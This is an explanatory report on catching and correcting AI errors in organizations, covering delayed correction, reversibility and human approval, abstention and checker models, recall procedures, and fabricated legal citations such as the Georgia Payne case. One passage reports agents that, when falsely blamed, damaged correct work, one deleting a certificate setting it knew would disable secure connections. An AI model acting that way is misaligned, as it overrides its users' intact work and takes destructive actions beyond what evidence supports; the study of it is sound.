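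Stopping or reversing a faulty process can cause new errors if the correction relies on old information. Suppose a model misreads a delivery note, and a warehouse ends up with 100 boxes too many. If an ordering program corrects a share *k* of today's surplus *x*, tomorrow's surplus is

*x*′ = *x* − *kx* = (1 − *k*)*x*.

As in the earlier example of overcorrection, the surplus dies out only if *k* is between 0 and 2. But if the program uses the previous day's count, the equation becomes

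*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *kx*ₙ₋₁,

and the surplus dies out only if *k* is between 0 and 1. To see why, look for solutions that change by a constant factor *r* each day, which requires *r*² = *r* − *k*. If *k* is above ¼, the two values of *r* are complex numbers, which means that the surplus swings between positive and negative. Their product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the swings shrink only if *k* is below 1. At or below ¼, both values lie between 0 and 1, and there are no swings.

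The table assumes that the surplus was also 100 on the day before day 0. Negative numbers are shortages.

| Correction | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120% of today's surplus | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120% of yesterday's | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |
| 80% of yesterday's | 100 | 20 | −60 | −76 | −28 | 33 |
| 25% of yesterday's | 100 | 75 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 11 |

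A correction that works well with current figures makes the problem worse when the figures are a day old. The longer the delay, the smaller the correction must be. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* gives the general result, which goes back to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). With a delay of *d* periods, errors die out only if *k*, the share corrected each period, is below 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)), which is 0.62 for two periods, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. An office that learns of its errors ten days late should therefore correct only a small share of them each day.

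Amazon's outage included similar swings. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, automatic health checks alternated between success and failure, so the software repeatedly removed servers from use and restored them. This increased the load on the checks and slowed them further, until too little capacity remained. Staff switched off the automatic checks nearly three hours after network monitoring had shown the problem. The equation fits this case only loosely, because the readings were unreliable as well as late.

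An agent can also try to correct an error that never existed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks in which the work was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents did not have enough information to settle the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The worst model damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs. In one task, an agent recognized that deleting a certificate setting would disable a website's secure connections, and deleted it anyway. A gate that monitored the agents' behavior reduced the harm by 74 percent, but it used signals designed for the benchmark, which an ordinary office would not have.

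### Choosing between automatic action and human approval

Whether an action can run automatically depends largely on whether someone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the previous state exists, the person or agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it. Some other actions are compensable, meaning they can't be undone exactly but have an acceptable remedy, such as a refund.

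*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy before every destructive action, so that any action within the system's control can be undone. This works only if the copy survives the action. Grigorev's and Crane's backups disappeared from their view along with the databases, and both needed the hosting company to recover the data.

Undoing an action also becomes riskier with time. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an earlier copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

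The table below lists suggested rules for common combinations of reversibility, harm and time. It covers only civilian work, because a mistaken military action can provoke a response that the organization does not control.

| Example | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Time available | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming mail | Yes | Small | Any | Automatic |
| Changing customer records | Yes, if a separate copy exists | Grows with the number of records | Any | Automatic with undo and a cap |
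| Deleting a database | Perhaps not | Large | Hours or days | Human approval |
| Responding to a suspected break-in | Partly | Large | Seconds | Automatic temporary block, then a human decision |

People may disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility, and Sufi later rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. A designer who is unsure whether an action can be reversed should treat it as irreversible until a test shows otherwise.

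Human approval has drawbacks. Waghmare and Sufi's approval rule would have required permission 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, or about 1.6 times per run. Approval also depends on the person catching errors, and Grigorev missed one while watching the agent work.

When delay is expensive, automatic action can be better even if people make fewer mistakes. In the incident with the malicious package, 15 systems ran it in an hour. Suppose each affected system takes three hours of work to clean up, and a person needs four hours to judge a suspicious package but is never wrong. An automatic system removes such packages at once, but 10 percent of them are harmless, and each mistaken removal costs five hours of work. The expected costs per suspicious package are

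automatic removal: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours

human decision: 0.9 × 4 × 15 × 3 = 162 hours.

Automatic removal wastes far fewer hours here, even though it makes mistakes and the person does not. Under the same assumptions, waiting for a person is better if a mistaken removal would waste more than 1,620 hours, as it would for a package that thousands of programs depend on. A registry could therefore remove obscure packages automatically and ask a person about popular ones.

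## Choosing checks and deciding where to put them

When an action needs approval, someone still has to decide what the approver should compare the output with and at what point in the process. The main options differ in cost and in how they fail.

| Check | How it works | Main cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model withholds answers it is likely to get wrong | Lost correct answers | It confidently repeats a common mistake |
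| Retrieval with quoted sources | The model searches documents and quotes the passages behind its answer | Reading the passages | A passage is on the right subject but does not support the claim |
| Checking each claim against its original source | A person or program opens the source for every claim | Grows with the number of claims | The source is false, or the output leaves something out |
| Second model | Another model judges the output | Extra model calls | It shares the first model's errors or trusts what a tool reports |
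| Person answers first | A person records an answer before seeing the AI's | Doing the task twice | The person sticks to a wrong first answer |
| Provenance label | A record of origin and past checks travels with the claim | Every tool in the chain has to carry it | Copying removes it, or readers ignore it |

### Abstention

The published test results showed that a model can lower its error rate simply by answering fewer questions. How much this helps depends on which answers the system withholds. Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a program withholds 200 of its answers. If all 200 are wrong, users still receive 100 wrong answers out of 800. If the program chooses the 200 at random, users receive about 240 wrong answers out of 800, so the answers they see are no more reliable than before.

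| How the program chooses | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Error rate of the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| By the probability the model gave its answer | 119 | 81 | 23% |
| By how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 169 | 31 | 16% |

The last two rows use figures from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models and found that, on average, 59 and 85 percent of withheld answers were wrong. Even the better method has a catch rate of only 56 percent in this example. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a model may repeat a memorized misconception consistently and with confidence, so this method can't expose it.

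Models vary widely in how often they abstain when the decision is left to them. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao et al., 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra's rate rose by 11 points, so it still chose a wrong option about a quarter of the time. The test may be too harsh on cautious models because the first version counts abstaining as a mistake, even when a model doesn't know the finding and should abstain.

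In the simulated criminal investigations in *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), GPT-6 models abstained on tasks where every model that answered lost points. Two of the GPT-6 models also abstained on a task that most models solved.

People who can consult a model that always answers may become less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about film details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 for each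 wrong one helped only a little. The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI gets wrong, so the drop in accuracy is not typical. The drop in people declining to answer is more worrying, because a reviewer's admission of ignorance often prompts someone to check the source.

A model that sometimes withholds advice also affects how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two of them. On the last two decisions, people in this group who rated their own financial skill highly accepted 53 percent of the advice, compared with 38 percent among those with similarly high self-ratings who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68 percent in the group with withheld advice and 73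 percent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, but some of it only suggested swapping one good option for another, so accepting it did not always improve the decision. With a less reliable model, greater acceptance would let more errors through.

### Quoted sources and claim-by-claim checks

Explanations and sources help people catch errors mainly when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped users reject wrong answers, but explanations could make them rely on the AI more. Sources and explanations both made users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

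*Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that earlier work on sources was limited because the AI listed them without explaining how they supported its answer. The user then has to judge the connection, and the dermatology physicians misjudged it when a wrong answer came with a plausible citation. A designer can make this easier by putting the exact sentence or table cell next to each claim, instead of linking to an 80-page document that the user has to search.

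Checking each claim against its original source is more thorough because the checker doesn't depend on the passages the model selected. It is also slow, taking an hour for a report with 20 claims at three minutes per claim. This method would have caught the error about the ship's cargo, but not the invented disease, because its sources existed but were false. It also misses omissions unless the checker looks in the source for what the output left out.

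### When the checker is a model

A second model can check thousands of outputs overnight, but it may accept other software's output too readily, much as people do with AI. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with models that audit software for security flaws. Each model received a piece of code and an analysis program's notes on which safety checks the code contained. Eleven model configurations from four vendors performed 16,572 audits using 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program). Each pair had one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired.

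Some of the notes were deliberately false. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared the results for these notes with those for true notes about the same operations in the code.

The model deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances. But it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions after false alarms (79 percent) than after true notes (67 percent), apparently because the alarms led it to look for the safety check, which the repaired functions contained.

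The researchers then wrote down their prediction and tested seven new models. Four of them found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws after false assurances. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. One exception to the general pattern was kimi-k2.6, which labeled most functions flawed and was not affected by either kind of false note.

Deepseek-chat could spot most false assurances when asked to check them, but it usually didn't dispute them during audits. It disputed the notes in 80 percent of its audit answers after false alarms but only 28 percent after false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check the claims, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances, while wrongly refuting 2 percent of the true assurances. It refuted every false assurance in a smaller share of functions, 36 of the 57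 compared, because one function can have several false notes.

The study also tested several remedies on deepseek-chat.

| Remedy | Effect on finding flaws despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | From 64% to 82% at first, but from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance |
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | None |
| Remove all assurances | None, and 10 points fewer flaws found when the notes were true |
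| Have the model judge the code first, then show the notes | About 5 points more |
| Check the notes in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | About 6 points more |
| Check the notes in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | From 54% to 66% on new functions |

The last remedy did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true, but it doubled the number of model calls. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance. False assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy on the new functions by only about 6 points, so the remedy more than reversed the loss. This may be because a statement such as "the code contradicts this claimed safety check" is itself a good hint about where the flaw is.

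Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and real tools make different mistakes. All the models came from Chinese vendors. The prompt asked each model to reason step by step, but most ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the strongest models. Still, the results suggest that designers should add a separate step to verify any "no problem found" result before a checking model sees it. The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant, which always passed, produced this false assurance.

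### People who answer first, and labels that travel

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer can form an independent view and use it to disagree with the AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, methods that make people stop and think, including this one, have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such methods failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

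*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on average, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, the average was 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. The trial included no planted errors and the AI scored well on its own, so the results don't show which order is better for catching mistakes.

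In the trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but its analysis still seemed to be influenced by those answers, which were in the same message. To get two independent opinions, a designer has to keep the person's answer out of the model's input until the model has answered.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. It leaves open whether answering first prevents harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first answer. There is also no good evidence that this order teaches people to judge better alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 adults practiced judging health claims. About a week later, those who had studied the evidence before seeing the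 AI's answer did no better without AI than those who had seen the answer first.

A provenance label helps the next reader decide what to check and helps an organization find copies of a wrong claim later, but it doesn't stop an error by itself. A useful label records the original source, the tool that wrote the claim and the checks the claim has passed. Software should store the label in a required field, because people can easily delete a label written into the text when they copy or summarize it.

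Direct evidence for such labels is weak. When Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code next to a false note, the model ignored the contradiction unless asked to check. Their test did not involve people, or claims that had passed through several documents. The ship and football cases suggest that a label would have given readers a reason to look further, but they do not show how many would have done so.

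### Where to put the check

Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain a false claim, and people use each document five times. Without a check, there are 100 exposures, meaning uses of a document that contains a false claim. Now suppose the office adds a check with a catch rate of 70 percent.

Checking documents at the source takes 1,000 reviews and stops 14 of the 20 false ones. The other six lead to 30 exposures. If each user checks the document instead, the work rises to 5,000 reviews, and 30 of the 100 exposures still get through. The number of exposures is the same because each one is checked only once in either case. A user who finds an error avoids it, but the next user has to find it again.

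The extra reviews become useful when any user who finds an error can trigger a recall. If users miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss a false claim is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. On average, 0.05 of the 20 false documents would go undetected.

| Arrangement | Reviews | False documents that are never recalled or stopped | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the source | 1,000 | 6 | 30 |
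| A check at each use, without reporting | 5,000 | 20 | 30 |
| A check at each use, with immediate recall, one user after another | Up to 5,000 | 0.05 | 9 |
| The same, but all five users act at once | 5,000 | 0.05 | 30 |
| The same, but all users miss the same errors | Up to 5,000 | 6 | 30 |
| Two independent checks at the source | About 2,000 | 1.8 | 9 |

The recall may come after some users have acted on the false claim. If people use the document one after another, an average of 0.43 users per false document act on the claim before somebody catches it (0.3 + 0.3² + … + 0.3⁵), or about nine exposures in all. If all five users act at once, a recall can only help them repair the damage. Irreversible actions therefore need a check before the first use, or a waiting period long enough for other users to report a problem.

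The figure of 0.24 percent also holds only if users miss errors independently of one another. If no user can detect a fifth of the false claims, perhaps because all users consult the same false source, about four documents escape instead of 0.05, even if the average catch rate is still 70 percent. Adding more users who consult that source would hardly help, but adding one who consults a different source might.

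Two independent checks at the source leave as few exposures as the recall system at its best, with less than half the maximum number of reviews. Making the checks independent is difficult because two people in the same office may use the same database and model. Later users often have other information, such as a supplier's phone number or a view of the cargo.

Even inattentive users help if they can report errors. Suppose the office checks every document at the source, and later users notice only 20 percent of the errors that remain. Without reporting, the six remaining false documents lead to about 24 exposures. If users act one after another and the first report of an error triggers an immediate recall, there are about 16. This requires no extra formal reviews, only a way for users to report problems and someone to respond.

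### Does checking use up the time saved?

Checking can take so long that AI no longer saves time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists also reported having more untested hypotheses and spending considerable time verifying outputs. As some stages of research get easier, experiments and validation become the bottleneck.

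*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) also reports that 44 percent of the scientists in the survey said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Of the scientists who saved time, 88 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time verifying AI outputs, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time on verification still gains over five hours. These are the scientists' own estimates, though, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The survey also doesn't show whether the scientists checked enough. In some fields, checking a prediction means running the experiment, which AI may not make any faster.

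Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on the cost of the errors it stops. On average, it saves time if

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of the check + cost of its false alarms.

In the earlier example, an organization produces 95,000 routine outputs a year, of which 1 percent are wrong, and 5,000 unusual ones, of which 10 percent are wrong. Each error wastes one hour in a routine case and 50 hours in an unusual one. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound outputs, wasting half an hour each time.

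| Hours per year | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching errors | 665 | 17,500 |
| Spent on checks | 15,833 | 833 |
| Lost to false alarms | 2,351 | 113 |
| Net gain | −17,519 | 16,554 |

If the AI saves 15 minutes per output, it saves 25,000 hours a year. Checking every output and handling the false alarms would use 77 percent of that time, while checking only the unusual cases would use less than 4 percent. The objection is therefore a good reason not to check every output equally, but a poor reason to leave the unusual cases unchecked.

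An organization that can't check everything can rank outputs by the harm an error would do, based on how many people will use the output and whether they can undo what they do with it. It should then start where each minute of checking prevents the most expected harm. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests similar criteria for choosing which hypotheses to test: plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. The model's own confidence can help with the ranking but should not decide it, because models make some mistakes confidently.

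The organization should also check a small random sample of the routine outputs. Some routine outputs will have serious consequences that nobody expected, and without a sample nobody would notice if the error rate rose. In the example, a one percent sample would be 950 checks a year, which would take about 158 hours.

People already give some AI outputs more attention than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required greater expertise. Some follow-ups asked for clarification or revision, so the share of requests followed by a check in the chat was smaller, though scientists may also have checked outputs elsewhere.

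### False alarms and empty approvals

A recall that anyone can trigger will also remove sound documents. In the placement example, 980 of the 1,000 documents are sound. If users wrongly report 1 percent of the sound documents they open, about 48 sound documents will get at least one false report. At 5 percent, the number rises to about 222, which is more than ten for every document with a real error. A report should therefore suspend the document only until one person has checked the source, and that person should tell whoever reported it what they found.

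People stop paying attention to a system when using it takes too much effort. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which giving clinicians large numbers of recommendations led them to accept fewer. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering AI results because evaluating them was so demanding.

Approval can become a formality for the same reason. Suppose one person has to approve 400 requests in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. That leaves time for 48 proper checks, so at least 352 requests will be approved without one, however conscientious the person is. Planting errors among the requests can show whether the person is catching them. An approval rate close to 100 percent isn't enough to tell, because the requests may all have been sound.

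The organization in this example should choose the 48 requests with the most serious consequences and give the approver time to check them. The rest can go through automatically if people can undo them and the organization caps how many take effect. Their records should state that nobody reviewed them, so that later users don't mistake an automatic approval for a human check.

The design of the approval step matters too. Most commercial AI writing tools let users accept all suggestions at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). An approval form can instead require a separate decision on each item, or have the approver enter the amount from the original invoice before showing the AI's figure.

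*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which people approve each step before they can see the results that depend on it, so reviewers can't use a plausible final result to justify a doubtful step. The paper reports that the workflow reduced failures. However, the researchers did not observe how long reviewers spent on each approval or what they looked at, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from careful human checking.

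## Correcting an error that has already spread

By the time somebody finds an error that got past the checks, other people may have copied it or acted on it. If someone pasted a paragraph from one report into another, withdrawing the first report leaves the paragraph in the second, whose readers may never hear of the withdrawal. Removing the error from every document also does not reverse decisions based on it, such as a manager's approval of a payment.

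Telling future users what to look for can limit an error's spread more than finding the last few copies. Suppose a false claim has 40 copies, and the organization uses its records to find 80 percent of them and gets 90 percent of those corrected. About 11 copies remain. If people reuse each one three times on average and catch the error 70 percent of the time, each copy leads to 0.9 new ones (the reproduction number), and the 11 copies eventually become about 110 (11/(1 − 0.9)). A warning that raises the catch rate to 90 percent lowers the reproduction number to 0.3 and the final total to about 16.

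### A recall procedure

1. Suspend every action that depends on the claim. Do this before investigating how the error arose, which can take months.
2. Use provenance records to find every document, database entry and decision that used the claim. Where the records have gaps, search for distinctive names, numbers and phrases, and ask each user who received the claim from them.
3. Correct each use, then reconsider the conclusion without the false claim. Someone other than the original author should decide whether the conclusion still holds.
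4. Notify everyone who acted on the claim, and anyone it misrepresents. Say exactly what was wrong, since a notice that a document "has been updated" gives readers no reason to revisit their own decisions.
5. Search again some weeks later, and put the original question to the AI tools in use. The claim may come back from a backup, from training data or from the web, as with the invented disease.

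Lawyers have publicly failed at the third step. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but he had described them inaccurately, and his correction removed the quotation marks without fixing the descriptions. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. Masnick (2026) reports on lawyers for an American advocacy group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Checking a correction with an AI research tool can also add errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading legal research tools that search real documents.

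### What the court database counts

Fabricated citations in court are unusually well documented because many filings are public and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. A worldwide database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had reached 2,334 such cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list had 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

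Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The material is usually invented citations, but it also includes false quotations and other arguments. Mere allegations are left out, with some exceptions that Charlotin describes as judgment calls. One case can involve many errors. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

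Some fake citations do not come from AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious cases from a brief. The brief's author denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

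Charlotin's quarterly case counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in court. But part of the decline may reflect a delay in finding cases. The 2026 counts add up to 1,390 of the database's 2,334 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 law journal article by Haber, gives the total on March 1 as only 979. If two-thirds of the first quarter's cases came from January and February, the database should have held about 1,250 by then, so it was missing roughly 270. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow as well.

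### One court order, from draft to withdrawal

In most of these cases, a judge or an opponent stopped the false citation before it reached a ruling. But in the Georgia Supreme Court case *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a false citation became part of a ruling. Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before September 12, 2025 | Prosecutor Deborah Leslie uses AI to draft briefs against a new trial and a proposed order for the judge, without verifying the citations |
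| September 12, 2025 | The trial judge issues the order, denying a new trial |
| December 16, 2025 | The state's appeal brief cites further authorities that Leslie later withdraws |
| March 20, 2026 | After oral argument, the Supreme Court asks how nine faulty citations got into the order |
| March 27, 2026 | Leslie admits using AI and identifies 12 more faulty citations in her trial court briefs |
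| May 5, 2026 | The Supreme Court vacates the order and suspends Leslie from practicing before it for six months |

The order stood for 235 days. Leslie had not checked the citations, and the judge signed the order as drafted. Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, told the justices that he had not noticed the problem either, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations, but neither Fleischman nor the judge caught the problem.

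Leslie's own search for errors missed at least one misused case, which the justices found in both her briefing and the order. Counting that case and a nonexistent one from her list of 12, the order contained at least 11 faulty citations. An organization should not rely on the person who made an error to find every instance of it.

Leslie asked to have the false citations struck from her draft, and argued that withdrawing them did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling" (Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*). The Supreme Court instead told the trial court to issue a new order and barred both parties' lawyers from writing it, so someone without a stake in the old conclusion has to reconsider it.

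Payne may still not get a new trial, since the judge could deny her motion again on valid grounds. Fleischman said the delay would keep her in prison for months or years longer. The first step of a recall is to suspend actions that depend on the error, but nobody released Payne while the courts dealt with the order. Her imprisonment rests on her conviction, which the false citations did not affect, yet she bears much of the burden of correcting them.

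Two US federal judges also issued faulty orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither order went through the usual review, and that one of the judges said his office withdrew the order as soon as it learned of the problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Judge Julien Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting orders with AI, and Judge Henry Wingate now requires a second review, with a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft. Wingate's rule may be more durable, because staff cannot print a nonexistent case and the rule does not depend on them admitting that they used AI.

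### Two government reports

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The report came out on July 4, 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in it and alerted the media. The Australian Financial Review (2025) counted three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

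A corrected version replaced the report in early October, about 13 weeks after publication. Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, rewrote the reference list and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. It also agreed to a partial refund on a contract worth about $290,000 (Fortune, 2025).

No decision is known to have changed. Deloitte states in the revised report that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but Deloitte was judging its own work, much as Leslie did when she vouched for the Georgia ruling. According to Newsday, Rudge told reporters that the invented quotation was the more serious error because it misstated the law in a report that the government relied on. A false statement of law could change the conclusion of what was effectively an audit of legal compliance, even though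 a missing academic reference might not. An independent lawyer could settle the question by redoing that part of the analysis from the real judgment.

The second report came from the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission in May 2025. According to Haber, it contained fabricated sources that were probably AI-generated. The Washington Post reported on May 29 that experts had found citation patterns typical of AI, so the public learned of the problem within four weeks of the report's release. Officials first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues," then released a revised version. Haber is concerned about the effect on policy but does not name a decision that changed because of the false sources or their removal.

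In both cases, outsiders exposed the errors and the institution described them as superficial. Other governments have had similar trouble. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

### Does each reuse make a false citation stronger?

Haber argues that such errors contaminate professional knowledge. A lawyer or doctor accepts something an AI made up because it looks like ordinary professional work. Colleagues cite it, and each citation gives it more authority, until nobody can tell it from established fact. In Haber's view, human mistakes are scattered and usually caught locally, but one model can give the same false precedent to lawyers at different firms, who then appear to confirm each other.

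The same AI error can appear in several documents through reuse, when one document copies another, or through shared error, when a model makes the same mistake more than once. Showing reuse requires a trail from one document to the next. If two lawyers cite the same nonexistent case, one may have copied the other, or the same model may have generated it twice. If they cite different nonexistent cases, the error has not been reused or shared, and the number of such citations measures only how often models generate false cases and lawyers fail to check them.

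| Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| The 2,334 court cases | Many inventions; the total does not indicate how often anyone copied one |
| The Georgia order | Reuse, from the prosecutor's draft to a judge's ruling |
| The corrected brief with more fake cases | Apparently new inventions |
| Package names that five AI models all invented | Shared error |
| An invented package name in 237 code repositories | Reuse through copied instruction files |

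Errors therefore do get reused, and in Georgia a judge's signature gave the false citations more authority, as Haber predicts. But the error spread only a short way before the next court stopped it. The clearest case of an error being copied widely comes from software.

Haber's main statistics are good evidence that AI led to many more fabricated citations, but they do not measure whether later lawyers reused them. A search of federal court opinions from 1980 to 2022 found no lawyer sanctioned under the main federal rule for citing nonexistent cases, while Charlotin's database had more than 75 federal cases by July 2025. The first figure comes from a keyword search for sanctions and the second from a curated collection of hallucination cases, but the increase is probably too large for that difference to explain. Haber also claims that errors become more frequent as models improve, which fits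 poorly with the falling court figures and with Charlotin's explanation for them.

Haber points out that undetected spread would be missing from the record, which contains only cases that somebody caught. If people catch 90 percent of filings with fabricated citations, and the database records all of those, the 2,334 known cases imply about 260 unknown ones. If they catch 10 percent, there are about 21,000 unknown ones. The total alone is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Haber concedes that the effect is difficult to prove and does not propose a formal way to detect it.

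Researchers could still test the idea. They could check every citation in a random sample of filings to estimate how many false ones go unnoticed. They could also search later filings for the names of known fabricated cases. To tell whether a repeated name was copied or produced independently by a model, they could ask the same models the same legal questions many times and see whether the name recurs. The search would have to exclude rulings that mention a fake case only to condemn it. The Georgia opinion names one in a footnote, for example, so a search for that name may now return a genuine Supreme Court opinion. A careless reader, or a model given only a fragment of the opinion, could take it as confirmation that the case exists.

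Shortly before the Payne argument, Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, said that the harm from false citations is "relatively minimal" as long as judges read the cases, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). His court did read them in Payne, but the trial judge had not. False citations are also relatively easy to catch in law, because the sources are public and the opposing side gains from finding mistakes. A consultant's report may have neither public sources nor an opponent, so even if courts rarely repeated false citations, that would be weak evidence about other professions.

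### Who has to report or repair the error

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers, who develop AI systems or models, and deployers, who use systems in their work. Three sets of rules could apply to hallucinations.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Fit with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override it | Covers tools meant to help judges research the law, but not ordinary report writing |
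| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, usually within 15 days | Rarely serious enough, unless it affects something like a person's right to a fair trial |
| Systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Doubtful, because weaker models hallucinate too |

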